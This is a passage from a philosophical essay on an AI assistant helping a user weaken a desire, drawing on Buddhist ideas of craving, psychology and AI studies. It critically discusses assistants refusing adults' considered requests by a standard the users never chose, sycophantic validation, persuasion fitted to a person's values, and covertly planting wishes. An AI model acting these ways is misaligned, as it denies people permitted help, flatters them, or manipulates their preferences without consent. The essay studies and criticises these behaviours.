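It is also unclear when a person has to agree. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on someone dead set against adopting a child, until they adopt. They come to love the child so much that they are glad when they learn what the government did. This influence passes a common test, which is whether people approve of it afterwards, but it is clearly incompatible with autonomy. Lena's gratitude in six months would therefore not show that she had consented today. Asking what she wants to want does not help either, because second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones.

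*The Desire Machine*, a paper on well-being, shows why neither the earlier self nor the later self can be the only judge of a change in desire. If people evaluate a change by the desires they have before it, almost any change looks bad, and it follows that children should never give up wanting to be astronauts. If they evaluate it by the desires they will have afterwards, the best change is whichever makes their desires easiest to satisfy. The ideal would then be a machine that made people want everything that actually happens, and they would become lethargic. Pettigrew prefers to average the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, giving some more weight than others, but he does not specify the weights.

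A more practical answer is to keep each step small. If Lena agrees to try a month of evenings without browsing, she can imagine the result fairly well, and she will still be enough like her present self to judge it by standards she recognises now. She can then decide whether to take the next step. This does not remove the problem, since a long series of small steps can take her somewhere she would never have agreed to go, but she makes each decision herself and can stop.

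### Scope, information and withdrawal

Lena has to specify which desire the assistant may work on. "Help me stop wanting to buy clothes in the evenings" does not cover her pleasure in dressing well, her ambition or her spending on books. Enoch notes that people often consent to one thing *rather than* another. Lena may agree to lose the urge rather than stay tired, without agreeing to lose it rather than make some other change, such as to her working hours. If the assistant never mentions her working hours, it has narrower permission than it may think. The permission should also have an end date, since otherwise the assistant would decide when she had changed enough.

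Lena needs more information than she would for most services. She should know how the assistant means to change her desire, how likely this is to work, whether the company gains from the change, and what else she might lose, such as an interest she shares with a friend. The assistant should also tell her that she may approve of the result partly because the process has changed her standards. Colburn's idea of covert influence is a useful check. If the assistant's influence would stop working once Lena understood it, she has not been told enough.

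One awkward exception, which Colburn mentions in a footnote, is that someone who has failed at open character planning might decide to put themselves in the hands of a master of covert preference change. The decision to use covert methods would itself be open. Lena could presumably agree to this if she understood in general what she was agreeing to, as people do with hypnosis. But she could not monitor what the assistant was doing, so her permission would have to be narrower and other people would have to be able to check it.

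Withdrawal of consent is the hardest of these conditions to specify. Suppose Lena asks for help on Sunday, and on Tuesday night she tells the assistant to leave her alone because she has found a coat. She may have changed her mind, or the craving may have returned for an hour. She might have foreseen this on Sunday and told the assistant to ignore whatever she says on a Tuesday night.

Pettigrew discusses a simpler case, in which someone wants five minutes on social media but knows they will want thirty once they log on. They can install an app beforehand that logs them off. Most people sympathise with the earlier self, because the person soon returns to the original preference. But Pettigrew notes that many theorists think removing options reduces autonomy. If so, the app makes the later self less autonomous.

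Lena could bind herself on Sunday to a 24-hour delay on all purchases, and the delay could reasonably hold on Tuesday, since it affects only when she gets the coat. But if the assistant kept working on her desires after she told it to stop, it would be changing the wants of someone who was objecting at that moment. The safer rule is that the assistant always ends this work when she says "stop", whatever her reason, and does not argue. It will sometimes stop because of a craving that would have passed by morning, but she can start again on Wednesday.

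If the assistant has already weakened her interest in clothes, withdrawing her consent will not by itself restore it. She may also no longer want to withdraw, because the desire that would have made her object is gone. This is another reason to take small steps and to keep a record, in her own words, of what she originally asked for.

### "She wants it and agreed to it, so it is not paternalism"

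This argument is mostly sound, but its conclusion depends only on Lena's consent. Paternalism requires acting without the person's consent, so the assistant is not acting paternalistically if Lena has given informed and voluntary permission and it keeps within that permission. Her wanting the change does not help to establish this, since the assistant could act on a real desire of hers without asking, and that would be paternalism if it did so for her own good.

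Requiring an aspiration also protects people who would agree to a change they do not want, perhaps to please a partner or get through a form. In Enoch's terms, permission respects Lena's sovereignty, and an aspiration of her own makes it more likely that the change will fit her deep commitments.

The argument also covers only what Lena agreed to, and only for as long as she agrees. An act can also be wrong without being paternalistic. David Zimmerman's *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) concerns people who compromise their own autonomy by the way they induce preferences in themselves. An assistant could help someone do this with their full agreement, and nobody would be acting paternalistically towards them.

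### Grading a person's wishes

The most serious objection to the proposal is that the assistant would refuse some adults who have thought about what they want and given clear permission. If a colleague of Lena's had lost his ambition, missed it, and asked for help in wanting promotion again, the assistant would refuse because he wasn't asking to be less driven by craving. If Lena asked for help to stop wanting clothes, but said cheerfully that she only wanted people to admire her for it, the assistant would refuse her too, because her wish for admiration is itself craving.

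The assistant has then judged their wishes by a Buddhist standard that perhaps neither of them holds, and decided that their reasons for changing are not good enough. If it refuses for their own good, it has put its judgement above theirs. The proposal was supposed to avoid paternalism by having the assistant act only on the user's own wishes. But if the assistant decides which of those wishes count, the paternalism seems to return at an earlier stage.

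The usual reply is that declining to help is different from interfering. The colleague can still work on his ambition by himself, with a coach or with another assistant. A surgeon who declines to perform a cosmetic operation does not stop the patient from having it elsewhere, and the patient's consent permits the surgeon to operate but does not oblige them to. Likewise, a user's permission removes one objection to changing a desire but does not create a duty to change it.

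The reply is correct but incomplete, because it understates what can be wrong with refusing. Enoch thinks that respect for autonomy sometimes calls for actively helping a friend, even with a somewhat ill-conceived project, because this helps the friend write their own life story. He thinks this reason is weaker when injustice has shaped the friend's choice. No such injustice has shaped the colleague's choice, so the assistant would be withholding help that it has a reason to give. Refusing to help someone "for your own good" can also be condescending, even when it doesn't stop the person from doing anything.

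This problem is worse at scale, since one surgeon's moral objections hardly affect what patients can get. If one company's assistant serves hundreds of millions of people and helps them only to want less, it could change what a whole society wants without interfering with anybody. If other companies adopted the same rule, people would also find it harder to get help elsewhere.

A defender could answer that every assistant needs some standard. *The Desire Machine* argues that judging changes of desire requires a standard beyond a person's actual desires, because without one there is nothing wrong with coming to want whatever happens. An assistant that granted every request would probably help the Lena whose church had shamed her as readily as the Lena who wanted her evenings back. This is a good argument for having some standard, but it doesn't support the Buddhist one in particular, and a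 liberal might be satisfied with a standard that excluded only coercion, deception and serious harm.

Whether a refusal is paternalistic also depends on the reason for it. A company might decline because it thinks that changing desires is risky and wants its assistant to do so only in a narrow range of cases. This would not be paternalism, because the company would be limiting its own conduct rather than judging what is good for the colleague. But it would then have to explain why wishes to be freer of craving are the safe ones to act on. A wish to enjoy running looks at least as safe, and the proposal excludes it when the person has no thought of craving.

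The assistant could answer much of the objection by putting the tests to Lena as questions. For example, it could ask whether she would still want to give up clothes if nobody ever knew. She does not have to be a Buddhist to find that worth asking, and her answer might change her mind. If she says she wants admiration and is happy with that, the assistant can tell her plainly that it does not help with such requests, and why. It should not pretend to be unable to help.

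The objection is much weaker if Lena has chosen the standard herself. Someone who practises Buddhism, or who likes the idea, could ask for an assistant that helps with her wholesome wishes and questions the others. When it declined a request, it would be applying a standard she had adopted and could drop. But if a company applied the same standard to all its users by default, most of them would not have chosen it, and many would not know that their assistant was judging their wishes.

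## Whether an AI could tell the difference

Lena types, "I want to stop wanting clothes." Under the proposal, the assistant has to decide whether this comes from a wholesome desire before acting on it. The fourth premise is that an AI can decide this reliably enough. Three obstacles make this hard, and a more capable model would overcome some more easily than others.

### Three obstacles

A mixed motive may have no single right label. Lena wants restful evenings and she wants admiration, so "wholesome" and "craving" may each be partly right. If so, even a very capable model that could list her motives and estimate the strength of each could not find the single right label, because there isn't one. The narrower question of whether the wholesome part of her wish could sustain it alone usually does have an answer, even if nobody knows it.

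Lena may also not know her own motive. She could sincerely say that she just wants her evenings back, and be wrong. *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021) describes motives that operate outside a person's awareness. Psychologists measure them by having people write stories about ambiguous pictures and scoring the stories for themes such as power or closeness to others. According to *Social Media Unrest Prediction during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), these scores do not correlate significantly with the motives people report in questionnaires. Critics conclude that the story method is unreliable. Its defenders reply that it measures something different, and that people answer questionnaires partly as they think they should. If the defenders are right, a more capable model could help, because it might notice a pattern that Lena has missed, such as that she asks for help only in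 weeks when her sister has visited.

Even if Lena knows her motive, the assistant can only infer it from her words and behaviour. A more capable model could infer more from the same record, but if two people typed the same messages and bought the same coats for different reasons, no model could use the record alone to tell which person had which motive. It would need to see more of their lives, and that depends on how much access they allow, not on how capable it is.

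People have the same difficulty with one another. For *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, researchers filmed people in a short, casual conversation and had thirty strangers judge how much each person cared about affiliation, power and achievement. For all three motives, the strangers' ratings were related to how the people in the films described themselves. That agreement is little help when the self-descriptions are in doubt.

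### What the assistant could observe

The five tests for telling wholesome desire from craving differ in how much of the evidence anyone but Lena could see.

| Test | What the assistant could observe | What it could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The reasons she gives, and whether she asks straight after a card bill or on a quiet Sunday | Whether those reasons moved her or she thought of them afterwards |
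| Direct result | Whether she takes a shortcut to the reward that leaves the urge as it was | What she enjoys about a free evening |
| Self | Remarks about what kind of person she is, and comparisons with other people | Whether she is picturing the evening or picturing herself |
| Survival | Whether she carries on after a reward has gone | Whether she would carry on, while the reward is still there |
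| Completion | Whether she finds a new fault in herself once she stops shopping | Whether the wish has ended or she has stopped mentioning it |

The most useful signs are whether someone persists after a reward disappears and whether they are interested in the activity itself. Payutto says in *Buddhadhamma* that craving moves people to act only when they must act to get what they want, and that they avoid the effort if there is an easier way. Suppose Lena tells her friends that she has given up shopping, and they are impressed. If she then loses interest in the assistant's help, she probably wanted the admiration. If she keeps asking why the urge comes when she is tired, and describes the bad evenings as readily as the good ones, she is interested in the change itself.

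Persistence is easy to misread, though, as with the medical student who studied hard because he wanted respect. It is good evidence only once the reward has gone, and some rewards never go away. Lena's sister might lose interest in the parcels, but nobody can take away Lena's private picture of herself as a serene person. The self test therefore depends on private experience more than the other tests do.

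The assistant has to judge Lena before she changes, so her past may also help. If she deleted a shopping app last year and told nobody, she has already made some effort when nobody could praise her for it.

### The nearest measures in psychology

Psychologists have spent decades measuring distinctions that resemble the Buddhist one. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people have autonomous motivation when they enjoy an activity (intrinsic motivation) or value what it achieves (identified regulation). They have controlled motivation when they act to avoid guilt or protect their self-worth (introjected regulation), or because of rewards and pressure (external regulation). Harry, who sweeps for sweets, clearly shows external regulation, and Lena's wish to be above shopping looks introjected. These categories match the direct-result and self tests well, but motivation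 only has to be a person's own to count as autonomous. Somebody who has thought about it and sincerely values being richer than the neighbours is therefore autonomously motivated, even though this desire is craving by Payutto's tests.

The psychologist Robert Vallerand makes a similar division among passions, which he defines as strong inclinations towards activities people love and see as part of who they are. People with a harmonious passion pursue the activity freely and fit it in with the rest of their lives. People with an obsessive passion feel compelled to pursue it, often because their self-worth or other people's approval depends on it. The standard questionnaire, the Passion Scale, has items such as "I have difficulties controlling my urge to do my work". Marsh, Vallerand and colleagues (2013), in *Passion*, analysed 3,571 people's answers and found that the two kinds form separate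 factors, and that the same items work for leisure, sport, social life, work and education.

The scale is also reliable in that people answer related items consistently. Cronbach's alpha measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1. *Work demands, self-care, and mental health in lawyers* reports an alpha of .89 for harmonious passion and .93 for obsessive passion. *Associations of harmonious and obsessive passion with attitudes toward playing through pain* reports .87 and .89, respectively, among Chinese college pickleball players.

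Curran, Hill and colleagues (2015) combined 94 studies in *The psychology of passion* to see what harmonious and obsessive passion correlate with. Harmonious passion correlated at .39 with life satisfaction and −.53 with burnout, while for obsessive passion neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Obsessive passion correlated at .40 with rumination and .32 with conflict between the activity and the rest of life. Almost all of these correlations came from measurements at a single time, so they do not show that the passion caused the outcome.

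The two passions are less distinct in their motives. As one would expect, harmonious passion correlated strongly with intrinsic motivation (.57), and obsessive passion with introjected regulation (.50). But harmonious passion also correlated with introjected regulation (.37), and obsessive passion with intrinsic motivation (.32). The two passions usually correlate with each other as well. People evidently combine them, much as Payutto says they combine wholesome desire and craving.

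Obsessive passion is a fair match for craving, because it includes both the urge and the need to support one's sense of self. Harmonious passion is a worse match for wholesome desire. Vallerand's definition requires the activity to be part of a person's identity, which counts as a warning sign under the self test. The scale also does not measure whether the activity is worth loving, and Lena could in principle have a harmonious passion for buying clothes.

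Nonattachment scales come closer, because psychologists based them on Buddhist ideas. The Non-attachment Scale has 30 items, and *Group Mindfulness-Integrated Cognitive Behavior Therapy (MiCBT) Reduces Depression and Anxiety* reports an alpha above .80 for it. High scorers tend to do better on emotion regulation, dealing with other people, wellbeing and mental health. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* includes an eight-item version and defines nonattachment as relating to experiences "without clinging to or suppressing them". The reference to suppression helps identify craving for non-existence, since someone who merely wants a part of herself gone would not count as nonattached.

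In *Letting Go of Self*, Whitehead, Bates and colleagues (2018) developed a seven-item scale for nonattachment to the self. They define this as not being fixated on thoughts and feelings about oneself, and being able to deal with them flexibly without trying to control them. They built the scale with a sample of 445 people and confirmed its structure in samples of 388 and 338. *Toward New Therapeutic Mechanisms in Bipolar Disorder* reports that the scale's items came from a pool of 64, based on Buddhist literature and expert advice, and that the final scale had an alpha of .84.

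These scales measure how free of clinging a person already is in general, but the assistant has to judge one desire. Lena would probably score low, which is why she wants help, so a low score would not count against her wish. The scales also rely on self-report, and someone who longs to be serene has a reason to describe herself as serene already.

Addiction researchers distinguish wanting from liking, a distinction that depends less on what people say about themselves. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that repeated drug use makes people want a drug more and more without making them like it more. Wanting in this sense is a pull that cues such as the sight of a syringe can trigger, and liking is the pleasure of the drug itself. This fits Lena quite well, since she keeps buying clothes but cannot remember what was in half the parcels. It also fits Payutto's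 observation that people who crave are never finished. Berridge and Robinson separate this pull from considered wanting, which depends on what a person expects to be good and is about as near as addiction research comes to wholesome desire. But people can crave things they still enjoy, and they can calmly and deliberately plan to be admired, so the gap between wanting and liking would reveal only some kinds of craving.

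### Language models as judges of motive

The most encouraging evidence for the fourth premise comes from the picture stories. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) describes language models trained on 85,028 sentences to score stories for the needs for power, achievement and affiliation. The models' scores for individual people agreed closely with those of trained human coders, with coefficients from .85 to .89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the models and the original coders disagreed strongly, new coders sided with the models 85% of the time. In earlier studies listed in the supplement, agreement between human coders averaged .79.

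So a model can find signs of a motive that the writer may not be aware of. It learned this from many examples that experts had labelled using an established manual, and nobody has a comparable manual or set of examples for craving. The stories were also about invented characters, which gave the writers little reason to defend themselves, whereas Lena would be writing about herself to an assistant whose help she wants. Another study of automated coding, *Motivational Computing* (2026), found that its model did worse than human coders on idioms, metaphors and less explicit wording. People often talk about their desires in such language, as Lena might if she wrote that she was drowning in coats. The study recommends that researchers keep checking the scores by hand.

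Evidence on personality is more mixed. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models, without special training, score people's personalities from their streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched people's own questionnaire answers about as well as ratings by people who know them usually do, or better. The average of all seven models' scores matched best.

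In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) got weak and inconsistent results when they simply prompted GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, with interviews of 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. When they trained another model on some of the interviews and the matching questionnaires, its scores on the remaining interviews correlated with self-reports at up to .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, models without such training also did worst.

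These results may differ partly because they come from different kinds of text. *From direct scoring to cue integration* argues that diaries, interviews and social media posts are not interchangeable, because people tend to reveal different things in each. A request for help is unusual in that the writer is trying to get something from the reader. The paper also warns that a fluent overall impression from a language model can hide systematic errors in the scores.

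Stronger models may well do better, but what this research can show about Lena is limited. Wright's and Zhu's teams both scored a model as correct when it agreed with what people reported about themselves. That is reasonable for personality, but if Lena is mistaken about why she wants to change, a model that agreed with her would be scored as correct despite making the same mistake.

No published study appears to test whether a language model can tell wholesome desire from craving. In a fairly simple first test, researchers could collect real requests, have several experienced Buddhist teachers judge them independently, and check how often the teachers agree before comparing any model with them. Frequent disagreement would suggest that many requests have no single right label or contain too little evidence to judge. The researchers could then follow the people who made the requests for some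 months to see whose wish lasted after any praise for it stopped.

### Agreeing too readily

An assistant could also be too kind even when it has the evidence. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, they checked whether each chatbot validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing. They also gave the chatbots 1,000 other conflicts, each told once from each side, and counted how often a chatbot sided with both people.

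Across these four measures, Gemini's consumer app gave the sycophantic response in 57% of cases, DeepSeek's in 61%, Claude's in 64% and ChatGPT's in 82%. For all of them except DeepSeek, the rate was at least ten percentage points lower when the researchers used the interface for software developers. Most studies of sycophancy test only that interface, so they may well underestimate how sycophantic the apps are. Klem and Peters point out that some validation is good manners. Siding with both parties to the same conflict is harder to excuse, and even DeepSeek's app did so in 43% of cases, though far less often than its developer version.

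These models often seem to notice when people want approval. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models describe what a user was probably after. In datasets about personal conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions was "seeking validation". They could also make a model's answers more or less sycophantic by adjusting the parts of its internal activity that corresponded to such assumptions. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated part of this work on 300 requests for advice and again found a link between a model's assumptions and its validating replies, though a weaker one (a correlation of .31, against .62 in the earlier work).

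Cheng's team also had people rate the models' guesses, and the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy. The raters had not written the messages, so their ratings show only that the guesses seemed plausible. People also said they expected more objectivity from an AI than from another person answering the same question.

An assistant could therefore guess correctly that Lena wants admiration and respond by admiring her. This would strengthen the craving in her wish, even though the assistant had the information to do otherwise. More intelligence would not fix this, because the problem is how the assistant acts on its guess.

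Models may also attribute bad motives less readily than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. In some versions, the doctor reports him. Four recent Claude models rated the whistleblower as less self-interested than human participants did, by 0.1 to 1.5 points on a six-point scale. A smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, then explained a similar case in its own words. At most 1% of its answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

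They also examined the smaller model's internal activity for signs that it noticed self-interest but didn't mention it. They found none, so telling such a model to be blunter would probably not help much. Whistleblowers differ from users asking for help, and people may be too cynical about whistleblowers. But if assistants treat users the same way, Lena's assistant might not consider vanity until she mentioned her sister's joke, which she could easily leave out.

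### How many mistakes

Small error rates matter when an assistant has millions of users. In an example with invented figures, a company's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests for help with wanting something less, and 70% of them are mainly wholesome. The classifier that sorts the requests accepts 85% of the mainly wholesome ones and 20% of the rest. The second column shows the results if only 40% of the requests are mainly wholesome.

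| | 70% mainly wholesome | 40% mainly wholesome |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesome requests accepted | 595,000 | 340,000 |
| Other requests accepted by mistake | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| All requests accepted | 655,000 | 460,000 |
| Share of acceptances that are mistakes | about 9% | about 26% |
| Wholesome requests turned away | 105,000 | 60,000 |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, but the share of its acceptances that are wrong nearly triples because more of the requests are unsuitable. To judge how far to trust an acceptance, a company therefore needs to know both the classifier's accuracy and how common wholesome requests are among its users. Its marketing could change how common they are. Advertising the feature with pictures of calm, enviable people, for example, would probably attract more people who want to be envied.

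Sycophancy would make the figures worse. Suppose 70% of a million requests are wholesome, but the assistant believes people too easily and accepts 60% of the others instead of 20%. Of the 775,000 requests it accepted, 180,000, or about 23%, would be accepted wrongly. That is a fairly small improvement on the 30% it would get wrong by accepting everybody, and it would require turning away 105,000 people with wholesome wishes.

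### Which mistake is worse

Compared with accepting everybody, the original classifier prevents 240,000 wrong acceptances and causes 105,000 wrong refusals, so it does more good than harm if a wrong acceptance is at least 0.44 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The sycophantic version prevents only 120,000 wrong acceptances, which raises that threshold to about 0.88.

A wrong refusal denies someone help with a good wish, and the objection to grading people's wishes is strongest when the grade is wrong. A wrong acceptance often does little harm by comparison. If Lena asks mainly out of vanity, has consented and can stop at any time, she will probably buy fewer coats and boast about it.

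Wrongly accepting a request that comes from self-hatred or fear of a partner is much worse than wrongly accepting one that comes from vanity, so the classifier should need less evidence to refuse it. Self-hatred may also be easier to detect than vanity, since people who despise themselves often say so and few people say they are vain.

### Whether to ask her

Instead of judging from one sentence, the assistant could ask Lena what would be different if she stopped wanting clothes, or whether she has tried to stop before and who knew about it. Her answers would supply much of what is missing from the record, and they could reveal that her partner frightens her or that a joke hurt her.

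But questions also change the person who answers them. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often form their preferences when asked about them, and that the wording and order of questions affect the result. They conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". If the assistant asks Lena whether she wants her evenings back or just wants to impress people, she can see which answer is more respectable. She may give that answer sincerely and believe it from then on.

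This is awkward for the proposal, because a good question may also lead Lena to reflect wisely. She might never have thought about her evenings until the assistant asked, and then realise that she misses them. By Payutto's account she would have a wholesome desire, but the assistant would have helped to produce the desire that it needs to find before it may act.

The wording of the questions makes some difference. Open questions about what happened last Tuesday hint less at the preferred answer than a choice between a noble motive and a shabby one, and an account of a particular evening is harder to invent than a reason. The assistant could also keep her original request and wait a few days. If she brings up her evenings again, unprompted and in her own words, she is probably not just repeating what she learned from the questions.

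However, no test of this kind works for long if people know the right answers. Lena should know what standard the assistant applies, or it would be judging her in secret. But once the standard is public, people can tell each other what to write, and the classifier will accept more requests it should refuse. Behaviour over several weeks is harder to fake than written answers, so the assistant would have to rely on it more.

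Lena's answers about what she values and what she is ashamed of give the assistant more information about her motives, but they also help it choose arguments that are likely to move her. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to a person's background and values, the proportion who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. People noticed that the AI was influencing them more, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy or correct.

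## Which ways of changing desire the distinction would permit

An assistant that knows what moves Lena can use that to help her think or to play on her vanity and shame. So far the proposal has used the Buddhist distinction only to judge her wish. The distinction could also limit how the assistant responds to it, requiring the assistant to work through her understanding and forbidding it to use one craving to drive out another. A company would probably make fewer errors applying this limit than classifying motives, because it chooses the assistant's methods and can inspect them. It would still make some, since the same compliment can encourage one person and feed another's vanity.

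### Desire that follows understanding

Two discourses, the Kīṭāgiri Sutta and the Caṅkī Sutta, describe how wholesome desire arises. In Reading Faithfully's excerpt *MN 70 From… Kīṭāgirisutta*, the Buddha says that enlightenment comes through gradual training and lists the steps. Someone who has faith approaches a teacher, listens, remembers the teachings, reflects on their meaning and accepts them. "Then enthusiasm springs up", and the person makes an effort. The Pali word for this enthusiasm is *chanda*. Payutto points out in *Buddhadhamma* that the person applies wisdom in the steps just before enthusiasm, reflecting and accepting.

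If wholesome desire comes from understanding, anyone who wants to help Lena develop it has to give her something to understand and time to examine it. Frightening or flattering her might also change what she wants, but the new desire would not have come from understanding.

The discourses don't forbid other methods, so a limit on means is an inference from them. The Buddha promised Nanda heavenly nymphs, which counts against making the limit absolute. In support of a limit, Payutto writes that craving makes people careless about how they get what they want, while people who love the truth care whether their methods are right. He is describing how people pursue their own aims, but the makers of an assistant should be at least as careful when they pursue an aim on Lena's behalf.

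The sequence begins with faith in a teacher, which is a kind of influence. In the Caṅkī Sutta, though, students first examine the teacher for greed, hatred and delusion, and place their faith in him only if they find none. Lena could similarly ask who profits from the assistant. She would have good reason to hesitate if its maker earned a commission on clothes, or earned more the longer she talked to it.

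The same discourse, Access to Insight's *Canki Sutta*, also warns that reflection can mislead. The Buddha lists five grounds for belief, including "liking through pondering a view", and says that a belief held on any of them may be false. Lena could think hard about what the assistant tells her, agree with it and be wrong. An assistant that works through her reflection leaves her able to find the mistake later, but does not prevent it.

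### The sick man and his friend

Payutto gives an example of the opposite method. Some sick people can't find a wholesome desire for health by themselves, and they won't take their medicine until a friend makes them afraid of dying. Someone who then takes it in a panic is acting from craving for existence, which according to Payutto leaves the mind clouded and agitated, while wholesome desire would have left it peaceful. Payutto does not say that the friend did anything wrong.

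It would be hard to condemn the friend, because the man might have died and the medicine works whatever his reason for taking it. An assistant that frightened Lena could not use this defence. She has asked to be less driven by craving, so it is supposed to be helping with her motives. If it scares her out of shopping, she will buy fewer coats but be more anxious.

It also matters how the friend frightens the man. If the friend truthfully says that the man will probably die without the medicine, the man has a good reason to be afraid and can think about it. If the friend invents a deadline or keeps describing the funeral, he is relying on fear to persuade the man where the facts would not. Likewise, if Lena's savings would last three weeks after losing her job, the assistant could tell her so, but it should not send her this figure every night at the hour she is most tired.

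### What the assistant might do for Lena

Lena has asked for help to stop wanting clothes in the evenings. The assistant could go about this in at least seven ways.

| What the assistant does | Does this appeal to craving? | Does it need separate consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her information, such as how many parcels came this month | No, unless it chooses or times the facts to frighten her | No, her request covers it |
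| Asks questions, such as how she felt an hour after the last delivery | No, if the questions are open | No, her request covers it |
| Reminds her of what she said on Sunday | Rarely | Yes, for when and how often it may interrupt her |
| Praises streaks of evenings without shopping | Yes, to her wish to be someone who succeeds | Yes, with an end date |
| Shames her | Yes, to her wish to be rid of herself as she is | Yes, but consent would not remove the problem |
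| Filters shops and advertisements out of what she sees | No | Yes, with a way to check what it removed |
| Alters her tastes unnoticed | Not necessarily | Yes, though she could not follow what she had agreed to |

A ban on appeals to craving would not be enough on its own. Suppose the assistant makes every photograph of clothes a little duller each week, until coats look drab to her. It has not appealed to her wish for pleasure or admiration, but it has not helped her understand anything either. She would think she had simply lost interest in clothes, when in fact the assistant had caused the change by altering the photographs.

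A workable limit is that anything meant to change Lena's desire itself must work through her understanding, while arrangements that make this easier need her separate consent. A rule that let the assistant act only through her understanding would be too strict, because it would exclude a filter she had asked for. Payutto includes a suitable environment and daily routines among the things that wisdom recommends for good health, and a filter is similar, since it gives Lena evenings in which fewer things set off the urge. The filter would have to stay narrow, because if it also hid a friend's photograph of a new dress, or an essay in praise of dressing well, the assistant would be controlling what she could think about.

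Streaks are the most difficult case because many people enjoy them and nothing about them is hidden. A counter showing nineteen evenings gives Lena a reason to get through the twentieth, but the reason is the number, much as Harry's reason for sweeping was the sweets. Payutto accepts rewarding children for cleaning or reading only if the adult prepares carefully, is confident that the child will come to love cleanliness or knowledge, and keeps helping until this happens. Otherwise the reward feeds craving, and he fears a generation that will do nothing good without a reward.

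The assistant could meet these conditions by keeping count for two weeks, asking Lena what the free evenings were like, and then removing the counter. If she is upset to lose it, she has probably started to crave the streak. But a company may well want to keep the counter, since people who are afraid of breaking a streak open the app every day.

Shame is harder to justify. Shaming Lena would strengthen the self-disgust that may already be the worst part of her wish, even if she asked for a harsh coach, as some people do.

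### When the assistant plants the wish

In another version of the story, Lena has never thought of changing. Whenever she tracks a parcel, the assistant remarks that she seems to be getting a lot of them and asks whether it ever feels like too much. After six weeks, she asks it to help her stop wanting clothes. She now has an aspiration, and the assistant seems free to act on it.

The proposal, properly applied, rules this out. When the assistant made the remarks, it was already working to change what she wanted, and she had no such wish for it to act on. Her later request cannot justify what the assistant did to produce it. If it could, requiring an aspiration would protect nobody, because an assistant could always create the aspiration first.

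But teachers also give people new aspirations. In the Kīṭāgiri Sutta, wholesome desire arises after a person has heard a teaching, and few people would want to be free of craving if nobody had told them about it. A rule that rejected every wish with an outside cause would reject most Buddhists' wish to practise. Pettigrew's work on how preferences are formed suggests asking how much room the influence left people to make up their own minds. The student in the Caṅkī Sutta goes to a teacher after examining him and knows that he hopes to change people, whereas Lena only wanted to know where her parcel was.

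The assistant could therefore explain the Buddhist view of craving if she asked. It could perhaps also mention once, openly, that it can help people who want to shop less. It should not keep returning to the subject. If it has done so, it could stop and wait a few weeks to see whether she still wants to change. This remedy is imperfect, because the effects of the remarks can last longer than that.

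An assistant may also plant wishes without anyone intending it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) say that a system influences people if what they want develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. A company could estimate this by switching the remarks off for a random group of users. If 2% of that group asked for help with shopping, compared with 6% of those who hear the remarks, about two-thirds of the second group's requests would be due to the remarks, though nobody could tell which ones.

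### Three limits in mathematical form

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on AI influence that do not mention craving. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. Below, θ(t) stands for all of Lena's preferences at time t, and T is the end of the period. Each limit sets a maximum for some quantity, and the designers must choose that maximum.

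Inner coherence limits the conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗ · D(θ(t), s(t)) ≤ ε

Here D is the disagreement between Lena's layers in the situation s(t). It is high at midnight because her momentary want is a coat and her practical goal is sleep. The factor γ, which is at most 1, can make distant conflict count for less, and ε is the largest total the designers will accept.

The assistant could reduce the conflict by weakening Lena's urge to shop or by persuading her that sleep is unimportant. Kanwal and Tran would prefer it to protect the deeper commitment. In their example, someone takes on more work to support a family, the work begins to harm the family, and the person changes the goal of earning more. But nothing in the formula favors the deeper commitment. Nor does the formula rule out a Lena whose wants, goals, identity and values all revolve around clothes.

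Bounded influence limits how far the assistant may move her away from a baseline, such as how her preferences would have developed without it:

Δ(t) = distance between her expected preferences with the programme and under the baseline

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

Suppose Lena's interest in clothes is 8 out of 10 and would stay there without the assistant. With its help, her interest falls to 7, 6 and 5 over three months. The distances from 8 are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so a budget B of 6 would just allow the programme. But if she stays at 5, every further month adds 3, so a lasting change would eventually exceed any fixed budget, even if she welcomes it.

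Kanwal and Tran introduce the other maximum, δ, to limit the speed of change, but because Δ is measured from the baseline, δ limits the size of the change instead. With δ at 3, Lena's interest could fall from 8 to 5 in a single month. Limiting speed would require comparing each month with the one before.

This limit also ignores the direction of a change, so an assistant that raised Lena's interest from 5 to 8 would use as much of the budget as one that lowered it from 8 to 5. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for cases such as addiction, where people's existing preferences already harm them. Lena's case may be similar, since without the assistant she would still be exposed to the advertisers.

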